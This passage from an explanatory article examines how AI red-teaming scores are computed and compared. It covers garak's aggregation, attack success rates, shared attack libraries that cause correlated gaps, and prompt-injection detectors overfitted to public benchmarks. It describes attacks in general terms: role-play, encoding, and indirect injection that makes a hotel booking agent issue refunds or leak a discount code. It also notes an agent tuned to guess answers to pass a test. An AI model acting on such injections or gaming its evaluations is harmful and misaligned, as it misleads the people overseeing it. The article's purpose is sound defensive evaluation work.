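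A Z-score can also change while the assistant stays the same. If the maintainers replace the group with newer models that average 60% on the role-play probe, with the same standard deviation, the Z-score for the assistant's 45% falls from +1.5 to −1.5. If the group consists mostly of models tested without guardrails, an application with a good guardrail may also get a high Z-score even if its underlying model is ordinary.

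garak's guidance for reading Z-scores is that about two-thirds of models fall between −1 and +1. This holds when the group's pass rates roughly follow a bell curve, and the maintainers run a statistical test to see how well they do. It becomes less reliable when most models pass nearly every time, because the rates then bunch up just below 100%. If every model in the group had the same pass rate, the standard deviation would be zero and the formula would fail, so garak sets a minimum value. In such cases, the size of the Z-score partly reflects the minimum that the maintainers chose.

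### From a whole scan to one number

garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how garak can reduce an entire scan to a number between 1.0 and 5.0, where higher is better, for users who need a single result. garak gives each pair of probe and detector two grades from 1 to 5, one for the pass rate and one for the Z-score, using boundaries that the maintainers set from experience. It keeps the lower grade, so a target can't earn a good grade merely by failing less often than other models.

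Next, garak groups the grades by tier, which reflects how important the maintainers consider each probe, and ignores everything below tier 2. It then takes the harmonic mean of each remaining tier, which low grades pull down more than they would an ordinary average. For example, the booking assistant's tier 1 grades might be 5, 4 and 2, and its tier 2 grades 5 and 3.

Tier 1: 3 ÷ (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/2) ≈ 3.16

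Tier 2: 2 ÷ (1/5 + 1/3) = 3.75

Tier 1 counts twice as much as tier 2:

(2 × 3.16 + 3.75) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.36

garak rounds this to 3.4. With ordinary averages it would have been 3.8, so the harmonic mean does penalise the assistant for the 2.

The penalty weakens as the number of probes grows. If a target gets a 1 on one tier 1 probe and a 5 on the other nineteen, its harmonic mean for the tier is still 4.2. With perfect grades in tier 2, its final score is 4.4. An assistant that gave its discount code to everyone who asked could get that score if only one probe tested for that leak.

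The maintainers warn that using this number in place of the full report is a security risk "without exceptions". They also say that garak scores are, by design, not stable over time. The same target with the same settings will most likely score worse on a newer version of garak, so a drop from 3.8 to 3.4 after an upgrade isn't evidence that the assistant got worse. Garak prints a checksum, a short code, with each score, and two scores shouldn't be compared if their codes differ.

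According to garak's *FAQ*, the results have no scientific validity, because probes don't share a common scale and users can't meaningfully compare scores from different ones. A 90% pass rate on a weak attack may indicate worse security than a 60% pass rate on a strong one. This is hard to reconcile with a method that averages results from different probes. The grades and Z-scores are meant to provide a common scale, but they depend on the maintainers' judgment of what deserves a 4 and on which models are in the reference group.

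### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the chance that a certain kind of attacker achieves a certain kind of goal. They consider a comparison of two rates meaningful if the chances being estimated are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and the rates measure those chances accurately (*measurement validity*).

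Coherence can fail even when two testers have identical results. Suppose a tester tries three templates on ten goals. The first template works for goals 1 to 4, the second for goals 4 to 6, and the third for goals 7 and 8.

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Goals achieved by the best single template | 4 of 10 | 40% |
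| Goals achieved by at least one template | 8 of 10 | 80% |

Researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both of the last two rows. If the tester picked the best template after seeing these results, that template will probably score below 40% on ten new goals.

Comparing rates for different kinds of harm is also doubtful, because nobody has made the sets of prompts equally hard. This affects, for example, a report that a model is weaker on adult content than on hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such a comparison to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in another. They accept the comparison if testers draw both sets from what people ask the deployed system, since the rates then show which harm occurs more often in use.

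Validity depends partly on whether the goals are harmful. Chu and colleagues, who published the 160 requests in the repeated-sampling test, reported success rates above 80% for "political activities" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in that category with OpenAI's usage policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material, so a model could answer them and get a bad score without doing anything wrong.

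The evaluator must also have similar rates of misses and false alarms on both targets, as the hotel's choice between models A and B showed. Chouldechova and colleagues add that equal overall accuracy isn't enough, because the errors can be mostly misses on one target and mostly false alarms on the other. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attack methods on three models and showed that the ranking of attacks can depend heavily on the evaluator. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first when they searched replies for refusal phrases, with a 96.0% success rate, and last when they used a judge model, with 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 replies they examined from Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English. Researchers also define harm differently, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines how those differences affect the results reported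 in red-teaming papers.

Using the same procedure on both targets doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, since one developer may have trained its model on the test. The procedure also doesn't always have to be the same. For example, testers comparing how a chatbot behaves in English and French need different prompts but the same definition of abuse.

Even when both conditions hold, a difference between two scores can be due to chance. If two models face the same 100 goals and fail on 20 and 26 of them, the only evidence of a difference comes from the goals that one model fails and the other passes. Suppose both models fail on 14 goals, the first alone fails on 6 and the second alone fails on 12. A fair coin tossed 18 times gives a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time, so the hotel shouldn't choose between the models on this result alone.

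The figures that AI companies publish about their own models rarely meet the conditions for comparison. VentureBeat compared what four of them reported about prompt injection in documents from the first half of 2026. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave results for several kinds of agent and, on one benchmark, for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test that used known attacks on connections to other software. Google published no injection test for Gemini 3, and Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark.

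The Opus 5 figures that Schneier on Security quotes are more comparable because several companies' models were tested on the same benchmark, with 15 attempts each. Attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure progress, these numbers can't be compared with the 33.6% that Opus 4.5 scored after ten attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, because the attacks were different. The 5.5% for Opus 4.8 is a better baseline.

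### How much a score can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the criticism by Chouldechova and colleagues but objects to the conclusion some people draw from it, that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. She proposes calculating how much a given result should change someone's mind.

Suppose the hotel wants to know whether its assistant fails 1% of the time or only half as often, and a scan finds no failures at all. If n prompts are independent tests, the clean result is more likely at the lower rate by a factor of

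(0.995 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ

With 138 prompts the factor is 2, and with 458 it is 10, which is fairly strong evidence. But when the choice is between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts gives a factor of only 1.3, and the hotel would need about 4,600 prompts to reach 10. A benchmark of a few hundred prompts can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures, but almost none about very rare ones.

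Kaur also claims that at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This is correct but easy to misread. A 1% failure rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding only one is also evidence for the lower rate, though weaker than finding none.

The same reasoning explains why a high attack success rate doesn't make a good test. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack works on an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it works on a safe one. If the attack fails, the evidence favours the safe model by a factor of

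(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)

If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt gives a factor of 9 in favor of the model being safe. If it works on 90% of both, the factor is 1, and the tester learns nothing from a failure about whether the model is safe. Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the point. Measuring them for a real attack library would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

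She also assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, but prompts in attack libraries often aren't. If a suite repeats each goal in many templates and languages, a clean result on 458 prompts could fall well short of the factor of 10. In the earlier example, 1,200 such prompts were equivalent to only about 152 independent ones.

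## How does a shared library make different tools wrong in the same way?

Tools that take their attacks or evaluators from the same source tend to miss the same weaknesses and mislabel the same replies. These correlated errors make agreement between the tools weak evidence that their results are correct.

### A gap that every tool has

Suppose an attacker can make the hotel's booking assistant issue a refund by hiding an instruction in a guest review, and any tool whose library includes this technique will find the weakness. If five toolmakers built their libraries independently, and each had a 60% chance of including the technique, the chance that all five left it out is

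0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01, or 1%

If all five tools use a single library with the same 60% chance of finding the weakness, they all miss it 40% of the time. The 60% is only an illustration, but the contrast would be large for any similar figure.

If the hotel initially thought there was a 50% chance that the assistant had the weakness, five clean scans from independent libraries would lower that to about 1%. Five from the same library would lower it only to 29% (0.4 ÷ 1.4), the same as the first scan alone.

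A missing technique can matter a great deal because techniques aren't interchangeable. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every method did badly against at least one model, and no model held up well against all the methods. So a library that omits one method might work well for one customer's model but miss the main weakness in another's.

Settings can also cause gaps. HarmBench has the target model always pick the most likely next token, so each prompt gets the same reply every time, and it limits replies to 512 tokens. Standardising made sense, because Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers and showed that reply length alone could change a success rate by up to 30%. But some models comply only occasionally, like the Llama 2 model that gave harmful answers when testers kept repeating a request.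 Such a model could pass every test that uses HarmBench's settings.

### A verdict that every tool copies

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested six evaluators on 300 replies, 200 to jailbreak prompts and 100 to harmless questions. Three experts labelled the jailbreak replies. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless replies and missed 12.7% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard wrongly flagged only 9.0% of the harmless replies but missed 60.9% of the harmful ones.

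Imagine five tools that all use HarmBench's classifier on a target with a true attack success rate of 20%. If the classifier makes errors at those rates, each tool will report about

0.20 × 0.873 + 0.80 × 0.268 ≈ 0.39

Five tools with Llama Guard would instead report about

0.20 × 0.391 + 0.80 × 0.090 ≈ 0.15

Either set of five reports would look like solid confirmation. A sixth tool with the best evaluator in the comparison, a judge based on Llama 3 70B, would report 28%, and it would look like the faulty one next to five tools that all reported 15%.

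Claims about an evaluator's accuracy can spread along with its code. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench's classifier as agreeing with people about as well as GPT-4 does. Two years earlier, Chao and colleagues had measured 78.3% agreement with experts for the classifier and 90.3% for GPT-4. The classifier's lower score may partly reflect different definitions of success. HarmBench counts an incompetent attempt at a harmful task, such as malicious code that doesn't work, as a success, and the experts for JailbreakBench may have been stricter. A toolmaker who adopts the classifier also adopts HarmBench's definition.

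### Totals that lean the same way

A library can contain every technique and still mislead, because the techniques with the most prompts dominate the total. Here is an invented library of 1,000 prompts, with the attack success rates of two invented models:

| Technique | Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 700 | 5% | 15% |
| Encoding | 200 | 10% | 10% |
| Indirect injection | 100 | 60% | 10% |
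| All prompts together | 1,000 | 11.5% | 13.5% |
| Average of the three techniques | | 25.0% | 11.7% |

Every tool that reports the overall rate from this library will rank model A as safer, even with a perfect evaluator. But a hotel whose assistant reads guest reviews should choose model B.

Chao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their list of goals. Earlier lists had many requests for malware but few about topics such as high-risk government decisions, so they put ten goals in each of ten categories. This balances the harms but not the attack methods, since a tester can still use 700 role-plays to pursue those goals.

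Libraries are also biased towards English. garak's documentation recommends five sets of text for its encoding probes, of which two are tagged as English and none as any other language. PyRIT's encoding scenario is modelled on those probes, so a hotel in Lisbon that ran both could test for English slurs twice without ever testing for Portuguese ones.

The popular goal lists also favor chat over tool use. JailbreakBench accepts only goals that a model can achieve by writing text, which excludes goals such as issuing a refund. HarmBench's 510 goals comprise 200 standard requests, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with background material, and 110 that come with an image. None of these groups is for agents that use tools. Testers may also use only part of a list, as the OpenRT tests did with HarmBench's 200 standard requests. This left out the requests with background material,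 on which Mazeika and colleagues had found that attacks succeeded considerably more often. The background material might be, for example, a profile of the person whom a misleading email should persuade.

### Five scans that count as one

For scores that someone averages, there is a simple way to express how much sharing costs. Let each of n tools measure the same success rate with an error of variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two tools. The variance of their average is

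(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent errors it would be σ² ÷ n, so the correlated tools are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the design effect again, with tools in place of prompts. Five tools with r = 0.9 count as 5 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 1.1 tools. Buying more of them hardly helps, since the formula can never exceed 1 ÷ r, and even a hundred tools would still count as 1.1. With r = 0.3, five tools count as 2.3.

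The 0.9 is an assumption. To measure r, somebody would have to run several tools on the same targets, determine the true success rates by hand, and check whether the tools' estimates were too high or too low on the same targets. Brokman and colleagues did part of this when they ran four scanners on four models and labelled replies by hand. However, they published a margin of error for each scanner without the direction of its errors, so their results can't show whether two scanners erred in the same direction.

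Customers also can't estimate r by counting each brand as one independent test. NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor and TrustyAI's package both use garak's probes and detectors. Someone who runs Giskard's own scan and then launches garak through Giskard gets attacks from two sources under one brand.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Software engineers studied a similar problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and if their outputs differ, the system uses the majority output. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because it cost so much. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have begun to experiment with the idea again.

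The method's advocates assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and every student got a different set because a shared set could have filtered the same faults out of every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

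Six of the 27 students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests, so sharing a university didn't explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on every one of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, the two would have been expected to fail together less than once in the whole experiment.

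About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. The students also gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

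Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, most of the students had little professional experience, and the result might not hold for other problems. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the usual calculations predicted, not that it was useless. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused them of misstating it. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the tiny failure rates life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence were too weak to make it an axiom.

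### Why hard cases cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together when nobody has copied anything. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, it is

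E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance. Independence would give only the first term, the square of the average failure rate. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard (apart from inputs that never occur). Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that both land tails 40% of the time in one set of conditions and 60% in another. If each set of conditions is equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

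The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Let the inputs be attack techniques, and let θ be the proportion of toolmakers who leave a technique out. Suppose half the techniques are famous, so that each toolmaker misses only 2% of them, and half are obscure, so that each misses 78%. The average is 40%, the same as before. But the chance that five toolmakers working separately all miss a given technique is

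(0.02⁵ + 0.78⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.14

The earlier figure of 1% was therefore too optimistic, even for toolmakers who had never seen each other's code, because it was based on the assumption that every technique was equally easy to overlook. Toolmakers who read the same papers and follow the same researchers on social media probably overlook many of the same techniques.

Eckhardt and Lee doubt that a single correlation coefficient can capture all this, because the chance of a joint failure varies from input to input. In the example, the correlation between any two toolmakers' omissions is about 0.6. The correlation would be the same if all five copied a single decision for 60% of techniques and decided separately about the other 40%, but all five would then miss a technique 24% of the time instead of 14%. The effective number of tools therefore indicates how precise an average score is, but not how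 likely it is that every tool has the same gap.

To see how much hard inputs could matter, Eckhardt and Lee made up a plausible spread of difficulty, since almost no data existed. They calculated that a voting system would need five versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion if the versions failed independently, but 17 once hard inputs were taken into account.

Adding versions can even make a vote worse. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a randomly chosen program fails 60% of the time, a majority of three fails 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. Likewise, if most judge models mistake a certain kind of polite, evasive reply for a refusal when it contains the forbidden answer, a larger panel would make that mistake more often. This may help explain why a vote among three judges did no better than Grok alone in the tests by Erez and colleagues.

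Deliberate differences between tools can reduce joint failures. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that what is hard for one team may be easy for another. The formula then uses the covariance between the two methods' difficulties instead of the variance, and a covariance can be negative. In an extreme case, one tool might miss 2% of famous techniques and 78% of obscure ones while another does the reverse. Each misses 40% on average, but both miss the same technique 1.6% of the time, compared with the 16% expected if their misses were independent. Real tools are unlikely to complement each other this well.

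### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The students in Knight and Leveson's missile experiment wrote their own programs from a shared description. But many testing tools run or copy one another's code, which adds shared errors to those that hard cases would cause anyway. The factor of ten in that experiment is therefore weak evidence of how large the effect is in scanners, where it could easily be larger.

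The students also had a good specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after researchers in an earlier experiment ran into ambiguities. A testing tool's equivalent is its definition of a harmful reply, and tools may share a wrong definition. They also have no equivalent of the trusted 28th program. The nearest substitute is a panel of human readers, and even JailbreakBench's three experts agreed with each other only about 95% of the time.

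Another difference favours testers. N-version systems usually vote, so two faulty programs can outvote a correct one, but testers don't have to combine scan results that way. If one tool makes the booking assistant issue an unauthorised refund and the payment record confirms it, the finding stands even if four other tools find no problem. Running more scans can still add false alarms.

Shared gaps are more dangerous than shared software faults because attackers look for inputs that work and then use them repeatedly. On random inputs, like those Knight and Leveson used in their tests, a joint failure might happen only once in a thousand tries.

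### Where the goal lists come from

Many tests that use different techniques still have the same goals, because their goal lists derive from the same earlier lists. AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, comes from the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues that introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient. In the same year, Mazeika and others ran the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition with its own list. Zou and Mazeika then both worked on HarmBench, whose 200 standard requests are described as "modelled" on those two lists. That wording doesn't show how many of the requests are copies.

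JailbreakBench reports that 18 of its 100 goals come from AdvBench, 27 come from the competition's list, which HarmBench later absorbed, and 55 are new. But an earlier paper on persona-based jailbreaks inspired many of the new goals' topics.

The two lists are also based on similar sources for what counts as harm. Chao and colleagues chose goals that match the categories in OpenAI's usage policies. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and used that summary as a guide when writing their goals. A harm that those companies left out of their policies could easily be missing from both lists.

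A tester who runs JailbreakBench after HarmBench may therefore repeat about a quarter of the goals. If two suites of 100 goals share 27, and the results are identical on those and unrelated on the rest, the chance errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.27. Together the suites still provide as much information as 2 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.6 independent suites. A shared evaluator is usually a bigger problem, because it can mislabel replies to all 100 goals in each suite.

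The origin of a goal seems to affect the score. Chao and colleagues tried four attacks on four models and reported the results separately for each source of goals. The strongest attack, which combines a prompt template with a random search, succeeded on all 18 AdvBench goals against Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but on 82%, 85% and 87% of the 55 new goals, respectively. Across all 16 combinations of attack and model, the success rate was higher on AdvBench's goals in ten and higher on the new goals in two. In the other four, both rates were zero.

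Chao and colleagues think this happens because AdvBench's goals are concentrated in certain kinds of harm. Researchers may also have developed the attacks on AdvBench's goals, fitting them to that list. Only 18 of the goals come from AdvBench, so each one changes the AdvBench success rate by almost 6 points, and the smaller gaps mean little. Still, someone who tested only on AdvBench's goals would have wrongly concluded that the random-search attack always works against three of the models.

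Copying a list also copies its weak entries. One of HarmBench's creators took 20 random requests from AdvBench, searched Google for ten minutes, and found what half of them asked for. The same kind of search found nothing for 20 HarmBench requests that come with background material. A model that answers requests Google can already answer may be breaking its developer's rules, but it gives an attacker little new help.

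Within two months of JailbreakBench's first version, nine other papers and Google's Gemini 1.5 team had used its stored attacks, its goals or its judge's instructions. Microsoft's documentation suggests that PyRIT users could build a quick check from a few HarmBench prompts. Reuse also affects the choice of evaluator. Chao and colleagues compared six evaluators on 200 jailbreak prompts, all with goals taken from AdvBench. Anyone who picks an evaluator because it did well in that comparison is relying on AdvBench, even if their own test contains no AdvBench requests.

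### One good library or five poor ones?

The best argument for sharing is that one well-maintained library may find more than five neglected ones. Software engineers had a similar debate. In 1997 Les Hatton argued that a vote among three programs of ordinary quality would usually be more reliable than one excellent program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked his reasoning against existing data. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote among three programs failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often.

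Hatton's argument also depended on the gain growing as the programs improved. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the ten worst programs from the missile data, the gain rose from 19 to 59, as he would have predicted. In another experiment, with 20 programs, the gain tended to shrink as the programs became more reliable. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 64 under one set of conditions in which the programs often failed, but only by a factor of 2 under the conditions in which they were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance which trend will apply, so Hatton couldn't promise that several versions would always be better value.

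The case for a shared attack library likewise depends on where the poor libraries have their gaps. Compare one library that includes 80% of relevant techniques with five that include 30% each. If the five have independent gaps, together they include

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

or 83%, slightly more than the good one. But if each poor library has 55% of the famous techniques and 5% of the obscure ones, together they include

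1 − (0.45⁵ + 0.95⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.60

or 60%, and the good library wins easily. The second case is probably closer to reality, because a small team will start with the jailbreaks that everybody knows. These are invented percentages, and to replace them with real ones somebody would need a list of relevant techniques that didn't come from any of the libraries.

The objection is about coverage, the share of relevant attacks that at least one test includes. Correlated error is about independence, or how much each new result adds to the ones a buyer already has. A hotel that runs the good library through five products gets 80% coverage and five reports, but together those reports give it no more evidence than one scan would. It would do better to buy one product, run it properly, and spend the rest of the money looking for the missing 20%.

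Sharing a library also makes companies miss the same techniques. Suppose 100 companies each test with a library that includes 80% of techniques. If the libraries are independent, about 20 companies will miss each technique. If all 100 use the same library, each technique is tested by every company or by none. The average number of companies that miss a technique is the same, but an attacker who finds one that the shared library lacks can try it on all 100. Anyone can check which techniques the open-source libraries lack.

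## What happens when defences are tuned to a public test suite?

When developers tune a defence to a public test suite, its score can improve much more than its security. A good result may mean only that the defence stops the attacks in the suite. Many testing tools draw on the same few libraries, so tuning a defence to one library also improves its scores in every tool that uses that library.

### How a suite loses its value

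Some researchers put a suite's prompts into their training data. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) takes 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, pairs each with a jailbreak version from a public collection, and trains a model to refuse the jailbreak just as it refuses the plain request. The test uses 100 other HarmBench requests in the same format. This training can make a model safer, since real attackers also copy public jailbreaks. But the model will have an advantage over one trained on other data whenever a tool tests them with HarmBench's goals. Prompts can also enter training data by accident, because developers collect text from the web, where the attack lists are public.

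A developer can tune a defence to a suite without training on any of its prompts. Suppose a supplier builds 20 versions of a guardrail for the hotel, and each version lets through 10% of attacks, but different ones. The supplier tests every version on the same 100 unrelated prompts and keeps the best. That version will let through only about five of the 100, by luck. On 100 new prompts it will let through about ten, like the others.

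Tuning a detector's threshold, the score above which it flags an input as an attack, can have the same effect. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, complain that published evaluations often tune the threshold separately for each dataset. They used one threshold for all 16 public benchmarks in their evaluation, which is closer to real use because the hotel can't adjust its guardrail to suit an attack it hasn't seen.

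Tuning can also fit a defence to a suite's mistakes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo test in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, but the inserted attack has overwritten the bill. The agent can't complete the task honestly, however good its defence is. A developer who repeatedly tunes the agent to score higher on such tasks might end up with one that guesses the amount.

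### Memorising, learning a technique and resisting new attacks

Suppose a suite contains a role-play prompt that gets the discount code out of the booking assistant, and the developer trains the assistant until the prompt stops working. The assistant may have memorised that prompt and still reveal the code in a differently worded role-play. It may have learned to resist role-play in general, but still reveal the discount code when the request is in Morse code. Or it may now protect the discount code against techniques the developer never tried.

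All three assistants would get the same score on the original suite. Other tests can tell them apart:

| What the assistant learned | The suite's own prompts | New prompts, same technique | New technique | Attack adapted to this assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular prompts | Resists | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A technique | Resists | Resists | Fails | Fails |
| General resistance | Resists | Resists | Mostly resists | Mostly resists |

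Real defences will fall somewhere between these rows. Testing on 100 other HarmBench requests, as in the consistency-training experiment, shows whether the model has done more than memorise the requests it was trained on, but not whether it would resist a different style of jailbreak.

New prompts also have to be really new. Attack collections contain many near-copies, and if a researcher divides a collection at random, some test prompts will have a near-copy in the training data. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) deals with this by sorting 25,000 prompts into 21,807 groups of close relatives and keeping each group together when it divides the data. It measures closeness with the Jaccard similarity:

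similarity = pieces of text that appear in both prompts ÷ pieces that appear in either

It treats two prompts as near-copies if they score at least 0.8. For example, if the prompts contain 50 different pieces between them, they need to share at least 40.

A dataset that is unfamiliar to one detector can be familiar to another. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that the developers of Meta's PromptGuard tested it on datasets unlike its training data to guard against overfitting, or fitting the training examples so closely that performance on others suffers. They published no competitors' scores on those datasets because the datasets were chosen to be unfamiliar to PromptGuard in particular.

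A lower score on new prompts doesn't prove that the developer tuned the defence to the old ones, because the new prompts may be harder. To find out, a tester needs to run both sets on a defence developed without access to the suite. If that defence's score drops just as much, the new prompts are harder.

### Hiding a whole dataset

Researchers who train a detector usually mix several datasets and keep a random part of the mixture for testing, so the detector has already seen other examples from every source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used a stricter test. He kept one entire dataset out of training, tested the detector on it, and repeated this for each dataset. He collected about 105,000 attacks and harmless texts from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four language models as they read the texts.

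With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.996 on the usual test to 0.912 on the stricter one. This means the chance that it would rate a random harmless text as more suspicious than a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With the other three models, the AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

Part of the drop may come from how Fomin combined the results. Each hidden dataset had its own classifier, and he pooled their scores even though one classifier's 0.7 may not mean the same as another's. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on pooling, also fell. It went from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, so researchers can't correct published scores by a standard amount.

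The classifiers may have learned to recognise the datasets instead of the attacks. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the final test (Fomin had merged two of the original 18) contained only attacks or only harmless texts. A classifier could therefore correctly label a business email from one of the harmless collections by its layout alone. A separate classifier identified the source of a text correctly 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not claim that this caused the whole drop, since removing the 14 shortcuts he identified hardly changed the results. He also tried seven standard methods for improving generalisation, but none closed the gap.

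Hiding one dataset may leave a closely related one in the training data. When Fomin hid HarmBench, for example, its forerunner AdvBench remained. He warns that the method understates the problem when datasets have similar origins. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) partly avoids this by training on four sources of jailbreaks and hiding five others together, including HarmBench, AdvBench and JailbreakBench.

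### A detector that learned one benchmark

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors that were already available to the public. Liu used three benchmarks: BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and programming advice; AgentDojo; and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu inserted some from another public collection, InjecAgent, into the names of products. For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless inputs. These are the shares of attacks that five of the detectors caught:

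| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

Of the 15 detectors, PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Overall, the rankings on these two benchmarks were almost unrelated. Rankings on the two agent benchmarks were only slightly more similar, so a buyer shouldn't rely on either alone.

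PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it. Following normal practice, the developers had left out the half of BIPIA's attacks that its creators reserve for testing. The 95.1% is for that half alone. With the other half included, PIGuard caught 97.9%. It had therefore learned what BIPIA's attacks look like inside BIPIA's documents, rather than just memorising individual attacks, but that helped very little on AgentDojo.

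The training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts, without the tool outputs that would surround them in an agent. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained one of those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs that contained one of the nine it hadn't seen. This comparison is fairer than one between two benchmarks because all the attacks appeared in the same kind of text. There was no sign that training on the 53 attacks helped, though with only nine unseen attacks, Liu could have missed a modest benefit.

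Despite the 2.1% result, PIGuard scored nearly three-quarters of AgentDojo's attacks above its default threshold. But it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test, and raising the threshold enough to stop those false alarms stopped almost all the detections too. It flagged one harmless message, which confirmed that a password had been updated, with full confidence. Blocking every output that PIGuard flagged at the default threshold would interrupt about 60% of AgentDojo's tasks even without an attack.

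According to Liu, the software company Mozilla.ai concluded in 2025, based on BIPIA's email and table tasks, that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. Anyone who chose PIGuard for an agent because of that finding would have relied on a benchmark that resembled PIGuard's training data.

A high score on a public suite doesn't prove that a defence was tuned to it, however. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five public sources of agent attacks used to train it. Its training did include instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs, the form that attacks take in both benchmarks. Liu searched only for exact copies, so may have missed reworded ones.

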